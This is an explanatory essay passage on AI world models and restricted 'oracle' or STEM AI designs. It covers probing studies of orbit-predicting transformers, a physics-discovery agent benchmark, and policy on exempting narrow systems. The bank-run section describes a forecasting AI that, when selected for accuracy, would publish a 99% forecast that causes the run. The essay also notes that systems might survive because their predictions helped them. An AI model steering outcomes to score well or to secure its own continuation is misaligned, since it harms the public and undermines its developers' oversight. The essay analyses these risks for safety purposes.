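Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a real network infers a hidden cause from its effects. They trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters and was trained only to predict where the planets would be next. It became extremely accurate, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

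Newton explained such orbits with a force between the planet and the sun,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force. They then used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all.

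The network had little chance of inferring a small planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit, but it didn't need the mass to predict the force. The fine-tuning data included two correct force values from every test system, and one was enough to work out the rest for anyone who knew that the force falls with the square of the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's formula every time.

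The same paper reports a related result for a network trained on games of Othello, a board game. When the researchers fine-tuned the network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had been trained to predict moves and had kept about as much of the board as it needed for that. MuZero's model similarly keeps what matters for reward and value.

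Two studies from February 2026 complicate the result for orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to look for the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. Fine-tuning the whole network gave a correlation of 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and training on this narrow data had weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

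Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted poorly and contained almost no readable information about energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the networks the answer. The researchers' probe of the orbit network yielded a formula that was only roughly Newton's, with 1/r² plus a leftover term. They found a trace of the force in the network but did not test whether the network uses it to predict positions.

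In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the force was missing. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were neighbours. The network had learned only a rough map, in which a circular orbit looked like four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added to make the transformers more stable, and varied how many past positions they received. The table shows how well linear probes could recover two kinds of information, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

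| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

Given 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Two positions cover too little of the ellipse for this, so a network given only two has to calculate how the planet is accelerating. The network given 100 positions predicts better, so greater accuracy did not bring it closer to Newton's law.

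This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a model narrow, because it shows that a network can predict very well without representing the cause of what it predicts. But Liu and colleagues got the network to represent the force by shortening its memory, without explicitly teaching it about gravity. Developers might make a similar change for an unrelated reason, such as saving computing power, and not notice that the model has begun to represent a new variable.

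### Why neither result settles it

Yudkowsky's story, about an intelligence with millennia to think, is not evidence about what any existing system can do. The orbit experiments concern small networks with one task. That task doesn't require them to explain why planets move as they do, and they cannot carry out experiments.

Language-model agents can do both. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) put 11 models into 22 simulated worlds with invented laws of motion. In some worlds gravity faded unusually fast, and in others invisible particles pulled on the visible ones. The agent placed test particles and tracked them, then had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted new motions. To pass, it needed a nearly perfect explanation and an error below 10%.

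The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36% within five attempts, because it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers. Even the best models consistently failed in worlds with hidden kinds of particle or extra dimensions. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimenting. In May 2026, leading models could often infer an unfamiliar law from observations but were poor at finding hidden things. Newer models are stronger, and the gap between one attempt and five suggests that further training could improve the results.

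Language models already know about people, so none of this shows whether a STEM AI would discover them. People would also be harder to discover than gravity, which affects every position in the orbit data. Human choices leave only faint traces in a set of chemistry problems, and representing those choices would hardly improve the AI's answers, so training would barely reward it. But a system that can reason about any puzzle might notice that all its problems use base ten and look for the reason, even if training didn't reward finding it.

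Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 on the orbits. Each model received a planet's path and the size of the force at ten of 450 moments, with no mention that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, though Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. So a system's failure to use a concept in one test is weak evidence that it lacks the concept. Someone checking a STEM AI for knowledge of people would face the same difficulty.

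### When a forecast changes what happens

When people act on the system's predictions, the outcomes depend partly on what it predicted. New data about those outcomes therefore contains information about the system, even if the original training set was perfectly cleaned of such information.

Suppose an AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which frightened customers all withdraw their money at once. If no forecast is published, the chance of a run is 2%. Publishing a forecast below 50% makes some customers nervous and raises the chance to 5%. If the published forecast is 50% or more, almost everyone rushes to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%. The table scores three forecasts with the penalty used for the chess networks, −log₂ of the probability given to what happens.

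| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.31 bits |
| 5% | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits |

The forecast of 2% would have been right if nobody had seen it. An AI that allows for the effect of publication forecasts 5% and is slightly more accurate. The most accurate forecast is 99%, because publishing it causes the run and leaves very little uncertainty.

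An AI's training determines whether it would arrive at 99%. If its developers use only records from before it existed, it learns to forecast 2%. If they retrain it on what happened after its low forecasts, it learns to forecast 5%. It can learn this without representing itself, just as MuZero could learn the effect of an unreliable power supply without a variable for electricity. Ordinary training of this kind would not then move it from 5% to 99%, because forecasts slightly above 5% score worse.

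If the developers release many versions with different habits and keep the ones with the best scores, trial and error will select a version that says 99%. A planner that knew how customers react, and knew that its forecast would appear in the newspapers, could find the same answer without a trial by treating its own forecast as a variable it controls.

One of the commenters on Byrnes's post had raised a similar problem at the level of whole projects. If companies run many prediction systems and shut some of them down, the survivors will tend to be those whose predictions happened to help them survive. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera to the next, which nobody finds alarming. But a camera's pictures rarely influence whether the company keeps making the camera, while a forecast of next year's budget might well affect whether the system that made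 it is funded. A regulator would notice a series of bank runs, but it would be much harder to notice forecasts that made customers slightly more predictable.

Byrnes argues that to learn how its outputs affect the world, an AI needs to know what it is doing and what follows from it. He would keep it from knowing what it is doing. The bank example suggests that this isn't enough if the developers select systems by their results, because selection can connect outputs to their effects even when the system can't. A commenter preferred to keep the AI from knowing what follows from its outputs, by excluding any data it had influenced from its training, but thought this would be very hard in practice.

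In the bank example, the developers could keep some forecasts secret and train the AI only on those. The best forecast would then be 2%, and causing a run could no longer improve the score. However, every published forecast would be a little too low. The method also doesn't work for forecasts that are useful only if they are public, such as weather warnings.

### Would people settle for the restricted system?

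Byrnes thought his oracle would be competitive despite two disadvantages: it can't learn by acting and receiving rewards, and it needs a person to carry out its suggestions. The operators could use it to improve AI by showing it a description of itself and asking how scientists might make that type of system better. Another commenter expected economic pressure to work against it, because people would pay for systems that act in the real world.

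Later developments favour the commenter. One of Byrnes's examples of a possible oracle was a future descendant of GPT-2, then a recent language model that only continued text. Developers have since built far stronger text predictors and trained them to act as assistants and agents. The model that ran Anthropic's protein project managed a budget and had access to email. A predictor with a broad world model is most of what a capable agent needs, and developers who keep it as an oracle give up the value it would have as an agent.

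Hubinger raised the same doubt about STEM AI, though he pointed out that better medicines or new materials alone could be worth more than most other uses of AI. He saw two further problems. A STEM AI might design other AI systems that could represent things it doesn't. It also could not help researchers make AI safe for people, because its own safety would depend on knowing nothing about people. It might therefore speed up the development of technology, including more dangerous AI, without making that AI safer.

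Keeping an AI ignorant of people also makes it harder to supervise. When people rate an AI's answers or correct its reasoning, their feedback becomes training data, and the AI can learn about them from it. Developers may have to choose between an AI that knows little about its supervisors and one they can supervise closely. The protein and weather models avoid this choice because developers can check their predictions against measurements, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a plan for a city is good.

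### Exempting narrow systems from a halt

Proposals to stop the development of general AI usually allow narrow systems to continue, so they need a way to tell the two apart. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, distinguishes them by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants to prevent the danger from systems that are high in all three. The rules would be stricter for systems with more of these properties, and limits on computing power would stop the largest models altogether.

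This works well for many of the systems that raise few concerns. AlphaFold is highly capable at one kind of task and takes no actions, so it has only one of the three properties. A pathology model remains narrow even if its internal states show which hospital a slide came from. Byrnes's oracle would be general and intelligent but not autonomous, so it would face stricter rules than AlphaFold. A STEM AI might also count as fairly general if it worked across all the sciences, and its ignorance of people would not exempt it.

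Generality in this sense is the range of tasks a system can do, not the range of things it represents. A language model restricted to printing chess moves does one task, so an inspector who tested only the finished product would call it narrow, although its world model is as broad as before. The developer could make it general again by removing the restriction. Limits on computing power don't separate narrow world models from broad ones either. A small model trained on web text may represent landlords and governments, while a much larger one trained on proteins represents neither.

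Narrow programs are also difficult to exempt because they can become part of more general systems. A protein structure predictor would qualify as narrow on release, but a language-model agent that used it could be autonomous, general and highly capable at biology. A rule that exempts each program separately would not cover such combinations, so regulators would have to reassess a narrow program whenever someone gave it to an agent.
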